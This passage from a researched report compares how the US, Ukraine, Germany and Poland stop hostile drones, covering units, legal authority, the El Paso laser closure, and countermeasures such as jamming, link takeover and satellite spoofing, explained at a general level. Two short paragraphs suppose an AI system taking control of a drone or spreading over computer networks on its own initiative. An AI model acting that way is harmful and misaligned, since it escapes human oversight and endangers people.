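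Larger figures also appear in announcements, including a combined ceiling of $4.15 billion for 10 contracts. A ceiling is the most the government can order under a contract, and it may order far less.

The border with Mexico was one of the task force's first big projects. The task force took under 60 days to agree on what forces there needed, a process the Army said normally takes two or three years. In four months it delivered more than $20 million of equipment, including 13 sensors and seven systems for disrupting or stopping drones, according to the Department of War's *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 Enhances Counter-UAS Capability*.

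The border is 1,954 miles long, so 13 sensors can only cover selected places. The Army cited reports of thousands of drone incursions there in a year. Guillot testified that soldiers and Marines had stopped or disrupted more than 100 drones over the year to March 2026. Many of those cases probably predate the new equipment. The Army's and Guillot's counts may cover different periods and can't give a success rate, but they suggest that most drones got through.

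Northern Command held a counter-drone exercise at the Yuma proving ground in Arizona in September 2026. At least 20 companies took part, with 15 to 30 chances to intercept a drone, according to *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026). Each company had to connect its equipment to the Lattice software so that the military could, in principle, swap one firm's radar for another's without rebuilding the system.

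The desert exercise at Yuma lacked many of the conditions that make drones hard to stop at home. The command's director of operations said there were few buildings or other radars there to interfere with the equipment. The next exercise will be the first in the series in an urban area, where he expects harm to bystanders and damage to property to be the main concern (Vincent, 2026, *Northcom’s next counter-drone demo will be its first in an urban area*). He did not give a city or a date.

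### Many small crews, in Ukraine

Ukraine faces attacks night after night and cannot wait a day for a team to arrive, so its interceptor crews set up before the drones come. The Independent's *Ukraine is leveraging its powerful* describes one crew at work on a night in late 2025. The crew clipped antennas and sensors to a light stand, unpacked monitors and controls from hard cases, and prepared a Sting, an interceptor drone shaped like a vacuum flask. When a target comes within reach, a pilot watching a monitor or wearing goggles steers the interceptor into it.

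These crews work alongside Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which use guns mounted on vehicles. Both kinds of unit are small enough to move between sites, and Ukraine can spread many of them around its cities and power stations. But a crew with a light stand can't watch the whole sky, so it needs someone to tell it what is coming and from where. Federico Borsari, a defence analyst at the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, said the interceptors' success depended on sensors, fast command and control, and skilled operators.

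Interceptors are attractive mainly because they are cheap. The cheapest cost about $1,000, while the drones they destroy cost between $10,000 and $300,000, according to Andrii Lavrenovych of General Cherry, a Ukrainian interceptor maker. This comparison understates the cost of interception because it leaves out the crew, the sensors and any interceptors that miss. Even so, Ukraine could lose several interceptors for each Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia uses most, and still spend less than Russia.

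The number of drones the crews stop is harder to establish. The crew's commander said the interceptors were effective but gave no hit rate, and Lavrenovych's company sells them. Both may well be right that the interceptors work, because Ukraine would hardly have gone from prototypes to mass production within months if they didn't.

Other countries are copying parts of the model. European governments have planned a "drone wall", a network of sensors and weapons along the continent's eastern borders that may rely heavily on Ukrainian-style interceptors. In the United States, Task Force 401 signed a contract worth up to $500 million with Perennial Autonomy, whose products include interceptor drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *JIATF-401 Expands C-UAS for USSOUTHCOM*. These countries can buy the drones, but no peacetime army can match the practice that Ukraine's crews get on most nights of the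 year.

### Police in the lead

Police are the natural responders when a drone's pilot is nearby, and the American government now wants local police to respond first. At Task Force 401's second summit, in August 2026, a Homeland Security official said the first responders would be "the local sheriff's office and the county police", as DefenseScoop's *One year in, America’s counter-drone task force* reported. The head of the FBI's drone programme said his agency was not meant to be "the nation's quick reaction force for drone incursions".

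Since 1 July 2026, a federal rule has allowed state and local officers who complete the training to detect threatening drones and, in some cases, disable them. They can also trace the operator, ask what the flight was for and start an investigation. Federal agencies step in if the case looks like terrorism. About 500 officers had completed the training by the summit, compared with Northern Command's 11 people, but the Homeland Security official pointed out that there are 300 professional American football games to protect and four times as many college games.

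The armed forces support the police with training, equipment and sometimes people. The Washington National Guard's 10th Civil Support Team, for example, normally looks for chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. EIN Presswire's *Washington National Guard advances counter-drone capabilities with new technology* reports that the team received a set of Anduril sensors and a week of training. The team can help police at public events on request, and some of its equipment can help locate the person flying a drone. In its review of the training week, the team recommended more practice for operators and better coordination with other agencies.

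Police also lead in some European countries. Germany's federal police set up a drone-defence unit in December 2025, and the armed forces can assist when the police need them.

At Task Force 401's summit, more than 200 soldiers, police officers, officials and company representatives discussed how to coordinate police and military responsibilities, and Ross told them there was "a ton of work to do".

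### How the four compare

| | Permanent base defence | Fly-away team | Ukraine's small crews | Police with military support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | No published figure; equipment already in place | Target of 24 hours | No published figure; crews set up before an attack | Depends on how far away the nearest trained officer is |
| Coverage | One base | Any base in Northern Command's area, but one at a time for each kit | Wide, if there are enough crews and sensors | Local; about 500 trained US officers by August 2026 |
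| Known costs | $6.1 million for 210 rifle sights and one jamming system | No published price for the kit | From about $1,000 per interceptor, without crew or sensors | $100 million of military equipment for the World Cup |
| Training | Continuous at US air bases in Europe and Africa | About 30 days before the Minot exercise | No published length; frequent practice in combat | One week for the Washington National Guard team |
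| Evidence of results | Guillot's estimate that US forces defeat a quarter of detected drones | More than 100 engagements in an exercise and at least one real success, by the command's own account | Claims by a crew commander and an interceptor maker | Counts kept by the agencies themselves |

A fast response depends mostly on having people in the right place beforehand, which is expensive for a country with hundreds of bases, most of which will rarely see a dangerous drone. Guillot treats the fly-away team as a last layer of defence for when a base's own defences aren't enough. This makes sense for repeated visits by unauthorised drones, but it would be a mistake to count the team as protection for a base with no defences of its own.

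The sources give little evidence of how well any of the four models works. Guillot's one-quarter estimate is the closest to a measured success rate, but he did not publish the numbers behind it. The Pentagon's watchdog is the most independent source, but it examined the rules rather than how many drones the crews stopped. The armed forces could learn more from their exercises if they published the number of drones launched, detected and stopped, along with any damage on the ground.

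None of these units was set up to deal with an AI system acting on its own initiative, and no armed force appears to have announced one that was. If such an AI were flying a drone, the existing crews would have to respond, and they might not realise that the drone was unusual. Police would have no pilot to find, and jamming the control link would achieve little if the drone didn't need one. Interceptors could still hit the drone, but neither they nor the crews' radars would be any use against an AI agent spreading over computer networks.

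## Who may order a machine brought down over home territory?

In peacetime, a crew that can bring down a drone may have no legal right to do it. American law counts a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime. The law defines an unmanned aircraft as one operated without the possibility of human intervention from on board, so the definition covers drones that steer themselves as well as those with remote pilots.

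Methods gentler than shooting a drone down can break other laws. Reading a drone's signals may count as wiretapping, and taking over its controls may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Section 333 of the Communications Act forbids deliberate interference with licensed radio signals, such as jamming. Jamming can also disrupt the radar, communications and GPS of passing airliners (Vincent, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, 2026).

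The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 further restricts soldiers by making it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress has authorised it. An Army unit therefore can't normally patrol a town looking for people who fly drones illegally. The military can still defend its own bases and lend equipment to the police, and the act doesn't cover National Guard troops under a state governor's command.

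### What Congress has allowed

Congress has dealt with these obstacles by writing exceptions. Section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, covers the armed forces, and section 124n of title 6 covers the Departments of Homeland Security and Justice. In December 2025, the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defence act for fiscal 2026, extended section 124n to state and local police. A July 2026 rule in the Code of Federal Regulations governs how they use this authority.

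| | Armed forces | Homeland Security and Justice | State and local police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defence secretary, who can authorise troops, civilian staff and trained contractors with security duties | The homeland security secretary and the attorney general, who can authorise their own personnel | A certified operator on the spot, within an operation that a senior official has approved |
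| What they may protect | Sites in the US that the secretary has identified, for missions such as nuclear deterrence, missile defence and air defence; other closed installations if he certifies them one by one | Designated sites and, since December 2025, anywhere the action is necessary to enforce the law or protect the public | People, buildings, large public events, critical infrastructure and prisons |
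| Means | Tracking, warning, jamming, taking control, confiscation and reasonable force | Much the same | Much the same, but only with technology on a federal list |
| Clearance with the aviation authority | Coordination before any step that might affect civil aviation | Coordination before any action that might affect civil aviation | Normally 30 days' notice, then a report within five minutes of switching on a system to stop a drone |

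The military's authority expires at the end of 2030. Before using it, troops must consider the risk to people and property and, when feasible, identify or warn the drone's operator.

The aviation authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation. Under section 130i, the transportation secretary can notify the Pentagon that its plans would harm aviation safety. The defence secretary must then consult the transportation secretary about reducing the harm, but the section doesn't give either of them the other's powers. The FAA therefore has no veto over the weapon, but it can close the airspace.

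Police officers have unusual independence in deciding whether to bring down a drone. The operator must judge that the drone is a credible threat and that stopping it is less dangerous than leaving it alone, counting the risk from falling debris. A supervisor of any rank can order the operator to hold fire, but cannot order a shot that the operator thinks fails either test. The police force may not punish an operator who refuses in good faith.

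Few officers are authorised to bring down a drone. A free online course qualifies them only to detect drones, warn their pilots and confiscate the aircraft. Stopping a drone in flight requires a two-week course at an FBI centre in Alabama, with a shorter version for prison staff. As of 1 July, the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials gave a total of about 500 in August, but that figure may include people who took only the online course.

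The legal basis for police jamming is also in dispute. Fox Rothschild's *counter drone technology coming to your town* (2026) explains that SAFER SKIES exempts police from the laws on aircraft destruction and wiretapping, but not from section 333. A bureau of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, ruled in July that trained police share the federal government's immunity. The wireless industry's association, CTIA, asked it to reconsider. CTIA argues that Congress chose not to exempt the police and that the immunity covers only people acting as the government's agents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). It also wants police to coordinate with phone companies before jamming. CTIA's members have an obvious interest, but its point about Congress is strong. The FCC's temporary permission to transmit lasts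 180 days and expires around the end of December unless the commission renews it.

### El Paso and Fort Hancock

Late on Tuesday 10 February 2026, the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, a city of nearly 700,000 people, up to 18,000 feet. The order was supposed to last ten days, and it grounded every flight at an airport that handles about 100 a day. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA did not tell the White House first. It did not warn the city either. Medical flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away, and the mayor complained that nobody had consulted the hospitals. The FAA reopened the airspace about eight hours after closing it.

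Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the military had acted against a Mexican drug cartel's drone and that "the threat has been neutralized". Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, replied that this was not what Congress had been told. Cartel drones constantly cross the US-Mexico border, and the FAA does not normally close an airport because of them.

Associated Press' *Pentagon-FAA dispute over lasers to thwart cartel drones led to airspace closure* (2026) cited anonymous officials who said the Pentagon wanted to go ahead with the laser before the two agencies had met to discuss the danger to airliners. The ten-day closure would have ended on 21 February, the day after the planned meeting, which fits the officials' account much better than Duffy's.

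It took longer to establish who had fired. It was unclear from the first reports whether anyone had used the laser at all. Later reports agreed that Customs and Border Protection officers had fired it near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside the airport. The Army had lent them the laser, according to Military Times' *US military eyes high-energy ‘laser dome’ for domestic air defense* (2026). In NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026), a US official said the target now appeared to have been a party balloon.

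Two weeks later, the military mistakenly shot a border agency drone near Fort Hancock, also on the Texas border. Reuters' *FAA, Pentagon sign agreement on deploying anti-drone laser system near Mexico* dates the incident to 25 February. The troops used the same type of laser, and the FAA then enlarged a no-fly area around the town. Ryan's *FAA, Pentagon Clear Border Anti-Drone Lasers* notes that this restriction was more limited than the one at El Paso.

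The two mistakes had different causes. At El Paso, the border agency used the laser before the FAA had finished its safety review, and the FAA responded with its bluntest power, closing the airport, which did more visible harm than the laser. At Fort Hancock, the troops didn't know which friendly drones were flying nearby. The July rule now requires police to make reasonable efforts to check that a target isn't a known, authorised aircraft. Section 130i contains no such requirement for soldiers, although Pentagon guidance may.

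The public still lacks a full account. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked federal watchdogs to review the use of the laser and the closures. In June, Congressman Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was still pressing for a report on what happened at El Paso, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report* (Lopez, 2026).

### What the agencies then agreed

In March, the FAA and the Pentagon's Task Force 401 tested the laser in New Mexico, including by firing it at the fuselage of a Boeing 767. They concluded that its automatic shut-off would prevent unsafe firing and that the beam could not do catastrophic damage to an airliner. On 10 April, the two agencies announced an agreement allowing its use along the southern border. FAA (2026) described the laser as posing no "undue risk to passenger aircraft" with proper controls. This completed the review that had been missing at El Paso. The review would not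 have saved the border agency's drone, because the tests assessed the danger to airliners, not target recognition.

On 12 August, Pentagon official David Bagnati said the department would sign an agreement "within days" with Homeland Security and the FAA covering counter-drone equipment at airports and other sites across the country, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon wants to deploy lasers, other counter drone tech in US* (2026). He also said that lasers were now approved for use at critical facilities and that microwave weapons were close to approval. It is unclear whether the agencies signed the agreement in August.

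The FAA then made it easier to tell which drones should not be near the border. In October it banned unauthorised drone flights below 400 feet in a 1.15-mile-wide strip on the American side, Gallegos (2026) reported in *El Paso drone operators impacted by new FAA drone restrictions*. With fewer hobbyists flying there, an unknown drone is more likely to be a smuggler's, though it could still belong to the government.

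On 9 November, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a joint memorandum on testing and deploying counter-drone equipment, but did not publish the text. According to their press release, the FAA will "quickly review" each proposed system, supply data on any danger it finds and suggest ways to reduce the risk. MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* adds that the departments will share data and coordinate their field tests. If the FAA still has concerns, it can restrict the airspace.

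The safety argument should now happen before a weapon arrives. That is an improvement on February, when the FAA and the Pentagon were still arguing as the border agency prepared to use the laser. But the published terms don't change who may order a shot or mention any shared list of friendly drones, and the FAA still has the same last resort it used at El Paso.

The FAA's reviews may be fairly quick. An official said the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone deployments and could clear some police systems within 24 hours, according to *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems*, a UA.News article relaying other outlets' reports.

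### Germany: the people on board

American law mostly covers which agency may bring a machine down, while the hardest question in Germany has been whether the state may shoot down an aircraft at all when innocent people are aboard.

In January 2003, a man stole a motor glider, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He eventually landed. Germany then adopted an Aviation Security Act that allowed the defence minister to order a plane shot down if someone was about to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop the attack. Several frequent flyers challenged the law, arguing that it would let the state kill them as passengers.

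The Federal Constitutional Court agreed with them on 15 February 2006. Article 1 of the German constitution makes human dignity inviolable, so the state may not weigh it against other interests, even a large number of lives. The judges reasoned that passengers on a hijacked plane are already helpless victims, and that the state would be treating them as objects if it killed them to save people on the ground.

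The government's defenders argued that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. The court replied that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be. It dismissed as unrealistic their claim that people accept this risk when they board a plane, and it rejected their claim that the passengers had become part of the weapon. The judges also worried about errors, since a minister on the ground would rarely know for certain what was happening in the cabin.

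The court held that shooting down a plane carrying only hijackers respects their dignity, because it holds them responsible for an attack they chose and can still call off. It also had no dignity objection to destroying an uncrewed aircraft. But it struck down the whole provision because the constitution, as the court then read it, did not let the armed forces use military weapons when helping the German states in a disaster.

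The court relaxed that reading in 2012 and allowed military weapons in exceptional, catastrophic situations. A year later it ruled that when a disaster affects more than one state, the federal cabinet must make the decision together, even in an emergency. A cabinet could not realistically meet while a small drone crossed an airfield. Under the Aviation Security Act, soldiers helping the police could until recently force an aircraft away, make it land, threaten force or fire warning shots. These measures are of little use against a drone, which has no pilot on board.

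In November 2025 the German cabinet approved an amendment to let the armed forces use weapons against drones in support of the police when there is a danger of an especially grave accident. The police remain responsible for ordinary cases. The amendment fits the 2006 judgment because nobody is aboard the drones, but it doesn't remove the danger to people underneath.

### Poland: an order further down

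Poland's Constitutional Tribunal reached a similar conclusion about passenger planes in 2008, when it struck down a law that allowed the military to destroy them. For drones, Poland has gone much further than Germany in delegating the decision. Its aviation law allows police officers, border guards, soldiers and even the armed private guards of protected sites to destroy, disable or take control of a drone. The grounds include danger to life, a threat to a protected site, disruption of a mass event, suspected terrorism and flight in restricted airspace.

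A guard at a Polish power station can therefore have legal authority to stop a drone that an American guard lacks, since SAFER SKIES does not cover private security staff and bars the police from delegating their powers to contractors. But a guard without a suitable weapon can do little with that authority. When many more people are allowed to fire, many more also need to know which drones are friendly.

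### Quick local authority or central clearance?

The main argument for deciding locally is the lack of time. Croatia had seven minutes' warning before the drone hit Zagreb, and a small drone that takes off just outside a base's fence may give the guards less. There are also too many incidents for a central office to handle. By 20 June, Homeland Security and the FBI had recorded more than 600 drone incursions at American World Cup venues, and federal agencies conceded in the July rule that federal teams could not cover the whole threat, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). Someone at the site can also see whether a crowd is standing under the drone.

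After El Paso, Brett Velicovich, who founded a drone company, told the Associated Press that the government needed to "simplify the authorities for who is really in charge" (The Independent, *What to know about the counter drone technology*). The operators at El Paso and Fort Hancock did not lack speed, although a single decision-maker would have been faster.

The best argument for central clearance is that a crew cannot see everyone it may harm. A jammer operator watching one drone doesn't know which nearby airliners are relying on GPS, and a laser crew may not know that another agency has a drone in the area. The FAA and the FCC can find out more easily. They can also compare results from many sites and withdraw a faulty system everywhere at once.

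The two approaches can be combined because they concern different decisions. The FAA can approve a weapon and its location weeks ahead, and a trained operator can then decide about each drone. Results from the U.S.-Mexico border offer some support for this arrangement. In September, military officials said that lasers had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks and that drone activity had fallen by 75 per cent, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). These are the military's own figures for a very short period, and the smugglers may have waited or moved elsewhere. An operator with this much freedom also needs to see where friendly aircraft are in real time, which the Fort Hancock crew evidently couldn't.

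Advance clearance works best at sites where trouble is expected, such as prisons and stadiums, for which police can approve a standing plan for up to a year. At a site with no plan, certified officers may skip the advance steps only if the drone poses an imminent risk to human life, and they must then notify the federal agencies within two hours. A drone heading for an unstaffed electricity substation might not meet that test, even if destroying the substation would cut off power to a city.

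## How can a drone or robot be stopped, and what does autonomy change?

A crew with permission to stop a drone can interfere with its signals, catch it or break it. American guidance favors interference. Task Force 401's July 2026 handbook, *Small Drones, Big Problems*, recommends deterring or disrupting the operator first and destroying the drone only as a last resort, according to Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Counter-UAS* (2026). This approach depends on the drone having an operator, and most of the less destructive methods stop working against a drone that flies itself.

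### Interfering with the signals

A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies that the drone and its operator use, so the drone can't make out its commands. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, quote a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret", who compares the link to a song playing from a speaker. The crude way to drown it out is to play something louder. If the listener can still follow the words, the officer would play a second rapper at the same speed as the first. Jammers can similarly transmit an imitation of the real signal, which is harder for a receiver to filter out than plain noise.

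The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses costs for Congress, compared the main systems for stopping small drones in July 2026. CBO's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* gives a fixed jammer a range of one to two miles and a handheld one about 550 yards. A fixed jammer can jam a whole frequency band or a single drone's channel. If it targets one channel, it has to stay on that drone until the drone is stopped, and can't jam a second drone on another frequency in the meantime. CBO's estimate of $1.3 billion for jammers at 100 bases works out at about $1.1 million per system, including detection equipment and installation, and each use after that costs only the electricity.

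Jamming deliberately cuts the drone's link to its operator, so the drone does whatever the operator set in advance. Often it doesn't fall, and some drones fly on. Some Russian drones turn back towards the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's unit uses this by jamming a drone until it turns back, stopping until the drone comes forward again, and repeating this until the drone runs out of fuel. Jamming takes a while to work, though, and a drone on a spying flight may already have its pictures.

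Defenders can also take over the control link by sending commands in the operator's name. They need to know exactly how the link works and how to get past any encryption. For a time, Secret's unit sent Russian drones a command to reconnect to their operator. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell to the ground. A full takeover is better because defenders can choose where the drone lands. Repeating a takeover costs little, but someone has to study each type of drone first, and the enemy can undo that work with a software update.

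False satellite-navigation signals make a drone miscalculate its position. Its receiver works out where it is from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Those signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a modest transmitter can replace them with stronger imitations. If the imitations put the drone two kilometres east of its true position, the autopilot steers west to correct an error that doesn't exist. The range depends on the transmitter's power and a clear line of sight, and each use consumes only electricity.

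The crew needs to know which satellite systems the drone uses. To steer it to a chosen place, they also need to know its true position, or it may come down on somebody's house. Nearby aircraft and phones may also pick up the false signals.

Interference can also move the danger elsewhere. Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up an electronic warfare system, and the later paths went around the system. A detour uses fuel and so shortens the drone's reach, but it may also take the drone over a place with no defences.

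### Nets, guns and missiles

A net stops a drone by tangling its propellers. A soldier can fire one from the shoulder, or another drone can carry it, but the launcher must be within about 300 feet of the target, and the person firing usually has to see the target. Nets are fairly cheap and need little training. The drone falls close to where the net caught it, usually in one piece, which reduces the risk to bystanders and leaves investigators more to examine. But an armed drone 300 feet away may already be close enough to attack.

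Defenders can also install permanent netting. CBO estimates that a chain-link mesh over a hangar costs less than $400,000, and it works without any information about the drone. Netting suits small, valuable targets, but bad weather can damage it and a coordinated group of drones can break through.

Guns are the most direct method, and ordinary bullets are very cheap. The crew needs to know the drone's position and speed accurately, because an unguided round can't correct its path and a small drone is easy to miss. Better sights and radar help but raise the price. Rounds with a proximity fuze also help, because they explode near the target without having to hit it. Machine guns reach perhaps a kilometre or two, and every round that misses falls to the ground, as the rockets did in Palmdale.

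Guns have a short range, but aircraft can carry them close to the drone. According to Breaking Defense (2026), Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence think tank, described helicopters and propeller aircraft with machine guns as a much more affordable way to intercept attack drones. He also called Ukraine's mobile gun teams "increasingly successful".

A guided missile follows the target's heat or a radar track and explodes when it gets near. According to CBO, most anti-aircraft missiles are built for large crewed aircraft up to about nine miles away, and they carry a high risk for anyone underneath. They are also expensive. According to CSIS figures in Air Force Times, a missile for NASAMS, a Western air-defence system, costs slightly over $1 million and a Patriot missile over $3 million, while a Shahed drone costs Russia as little as $35,000. At those prices, a Patriot missile costs about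 85 times as much as a Shahed.

The cost ratio leaves out the value of the drone's target. A $3 million missile is good value if it saves a power station. But Ukraine is short of Patriot missiles and needs them against ballistic missiles, which few other weapons can stop.

A drone destroyed in the air drops wreckage and sometimes a live warhead. In one recent attack, drone fragments fell on two districts of Kyiv, killing a woman and injuring four others, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

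### Interceptor drones

Interceptor drones fill the gap between bullets and missiles. Ground sensors guide the interceptor towards the target, and then a pilot or software uses the interceptor's camera to steer it into a collision. CBO puts their range at about six miles, roughly the same as that of the radars that detect small drones. After the collision, both aircraft fall, along with anything the target was carrying. An interceptor without a warhead poses less risk to bystanders than a missile does, but some models carry explosives.

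Most Ukrainian interceptors cost between $1,000 and $5,000. The American Merops costs $14,000 to $15,000, though the US Army secretary said larger orders could cut the price to between $3,000 and $5,000, according to Kurdistan24's *US Deploys Interceptor Drones Developed for Ukraine to Counter Iranian Attacks*. The Coyote costs $100,000 and is guided by a radar on the launch truck. Coyotes shot down several drones in an attack in Syria in 2023, but one drone got past all the interceptors sent against it and injured several allied Kurdish fighters, according to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran's Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*.

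The published success rates all come from people with a stake in the programme. In January 2026 the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* claimed that over 60 per cent of missions succeeded. President Zelensky gave an average of 68 per cent, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*. Serhiy Sternenko, a volunteer who supplies interceptors to the army, claimed 70 per cent in 2025 and mentioned a run of 17 hits in 20 launches, according to *Interceptor drones supplied to Ukraine's Armed Forces have already downed 444 Russian Shaheds and Gerberas*. The three figures may not measure the same thing, since a "mission" could include more than one launch.

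If interceptors cost $5,000 each and 60 per cent of them succeed, Ukraine would spend about $8,300 on interceptors for every drone it hit. The council also claimed that shooting down a Shahed with an interceptor costs less than a twenty-fifth as much as using a Western missile. If the missile cost $1 million, that would put the cost at up to $40,000 per Shahed, so the council was probably including other costs or assuming a much cheaper missile.

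Two other Ukrainian figures measure interceptor drones' share of successful interceptions, not how often interceptors miss. By the end of winter 2026, interceptor drones were responsible for about 30 per cent of the drones Ukraine destroyed, according to Romanenko (2026), in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*. Around Kyiv in February, their share was over 70 per cent, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*.

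### Lasers and microwaves

A laser heats one spot on the drone until an important part burns or breaks. CBO estimates that this takes tens of seconds, and the beam has to stay on a small moving target throughout. A 50-kilowatt laser draws about 150 kilowatts, so 30 seconds of firing uses 1.25 kilowatt-hours, which costs well under a dollar at ordinary electricity prices. Nearly all the expense is buying the weapon. The useful range is generally a few kilometres at most, and less in rain, fog or smoke.

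A high-power microwave weapon emits a burst of radio energy strong enough to destroy a drone's electronics. Unlike a jammer, it works whether or not the drone relies on incoming radio signals. Its beam is usually wider than a laser's, which makes aiming easier and may let it hit several drones at once, but its range is generally shorter.

A drone disabled by a laser or microwave weapon falls with its payload. A stray laser beam can also blind a person or damage a satellite, and stray microwaves can wreck other electronics. In July, the Congressional Budget Office still described both weapons as under development in the United States, though American crews had already fired lasers near the Mexican border.

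| Effector | Typical range | Cost | What the crew needs to know | What comes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio jammer | 1.6–3.2 km; 500 m if handheld | About $1.1 million per fixed system; electricity per use | The radio band | Often nothing |
| Link takeover | Within radio range | Little per use, after research on each type | The link's commands and encryption | The drone, ideally where the crew chooses |
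| False satellite signals | Depends on power and line of sight | Electricity per use | The satellite system, and the drone's true position to steer it | The drone, possibly far away |
| Net | 90 m | Low | Where the drone is, usually by eye | The drone, close by |
| Gun | Perhaps 1–2 km for a machine gun | Low for ordinary bullets | Exact position and speed | The drone and every round that misses |
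| Interceptor drone | About 10 km | $1,000 to $15,000; $100,000 for a Coyote | A track from the ground, then a view of the target | Both aircraft and any payload |
| Missile | Up to about 14 km for most types, against large aircraft | Over $1 million for NASAMS, over $3 million for Patriot | A heat source or radar track | Wreckage, missile fragments, perhaps a warhead |
| Laser | A few km at most | Under $1 of electricity | Exact position for tens of seconds | The damaged drone and its payload |
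| Microwaves | Usually shorter than a laser | Electricity per use | Direction | The disabled drone and its payload |

### What autonomy takes away

In the simplest kind of autonomous flight, a drone follows a preset route by satellite navigation. It needs no radio link to an operator, so defenders cannot stop it by jamming the link or using it to take control of the drone. False satellite signals can still send it off course.

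A drone that navigates by camera can fly without a radio link or satellite signal, so defenders can't stop it by jamming or faking those signals and have to damage it or catch it. Its computer works out its position by matching the view below to a stored map. Near the end of the flight, software can search the picture for something that looks like a target, then steer to keep it in the centre of the frame. Smoke might block the camera's view and a decoy might fool the software, but the drone would still be in the air.

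The V2U reportedly works without radio contact. Yuri Knutov, a Russian military expert, claims that the new Geran-5 attack drone also uses machine vision and a digital terrain map to choose targets, according to Hindustan Times' *Russia's new jet-powered drones mark latest evolution in air war above Ukraine*. Russian experts have reasons to exaggerate what Russian weapons can do, so his claim needs confirmation from wreckage. There seems to be no public count of drones in use that navigate by camera.

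Autonomy also makes a drone harder to detect. Radio sensors can pick up a drone's control link from about 2.5 miles away and may lead police to the pilot. If a drone emits no radio signals, defenders must rely on radar, which reaches about six miles, or on cameras and microphones, which CBO considers less practical for widespread use.

CBO's model defence for a large base costs $74 million and includes 12 fixed jammers, 16 handheld jammers and four interceptor systems. Only the interceptor systems would be useful against a drone without a radio link. The jammers make sense today because most small drones still have a radio link, but jammers bought this year may become much less useful before the end of their four- or five-year service life.

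The owner can't step in either, as the Fire Scout's operators did, because there is no link to restore.

If an AI system ever took control of a drone for its own purposes, how to stop it would depend largely on where the AI was running. An AI on a distant computer would need a radio link, as a human pilot does, and a jammer could cut that link, but an AI on board the drone could fly without it.

### Drones on a cable

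A fibre-optic drone can't be jammed, because its commands and video travel as light along a cable, thinner than fishing line, that it unrolls as it flies. Russia first used such drones in large numbers in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region, according to Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*. A radio-controlled drone usually loses its connection before it gets 10 kilometres behind the front line, while a fibre-optic one can reach 20, or even 40 in good conditions, according to Durfee's *ON 'FIRMS' Ground*. Some cables have been 50 kilometres long, according to RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026).

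Jamming is as ineffective against a fibre-optic drone as against an autonomous one. But a fibre-optic drone still has a pilot, who can change his mind and whom defenders can find. CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields* reports that one Ukrainian unit followed the cables back to a Russian drone base and attacked it. Defenders can also stop the drone by cutting its cable, but the cable is so thin that it is hard to hit.

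When other methods fail, defenders use guns and nets. By May 2026 more than ten Ukrainian units had a gun turret that finds and tracks drones but fires only after a soldier presses a button, according to Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym*. The Israeli army bought computerised rifle sights and put up nets after Hezbollah began using fibre-optic drones in Lebanon.

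The use of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly in Ukraine. They made up 70 per cent of the drones its National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026). The share is probably lower for the armed forces as a whole. They received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the state procurement agency in 2025, and by April 2026 they had received more than 92 per cent as many again, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). At that pace they would get about a million in 2026. Ukraine plans to make at least three million first-person-view drones (small drones that a pilot steers by video) this year, so about a third would be fibre-optic.

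The pace may not last. UA.News' *Russia Has Gained an Edge Over Ukraine in Fiber-Optic Cable Procurement* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the price of good fibre has risen from about $4 to nearly $30 a kilometre, and that cable for a drone with a 30-kilometre range can cost almost $1,000. Some Ukrainian makers are returning to wireless control or using $300 Starlink terminals, both of which need a signal. Russia buys its fibre in bulk from China and is under less pressure to switch. In November, its forces increased their use of fibre-optic Molniya drones, which are hard to detect because they fly at only 50 metres, according to NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026).

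### How much time the defenders have

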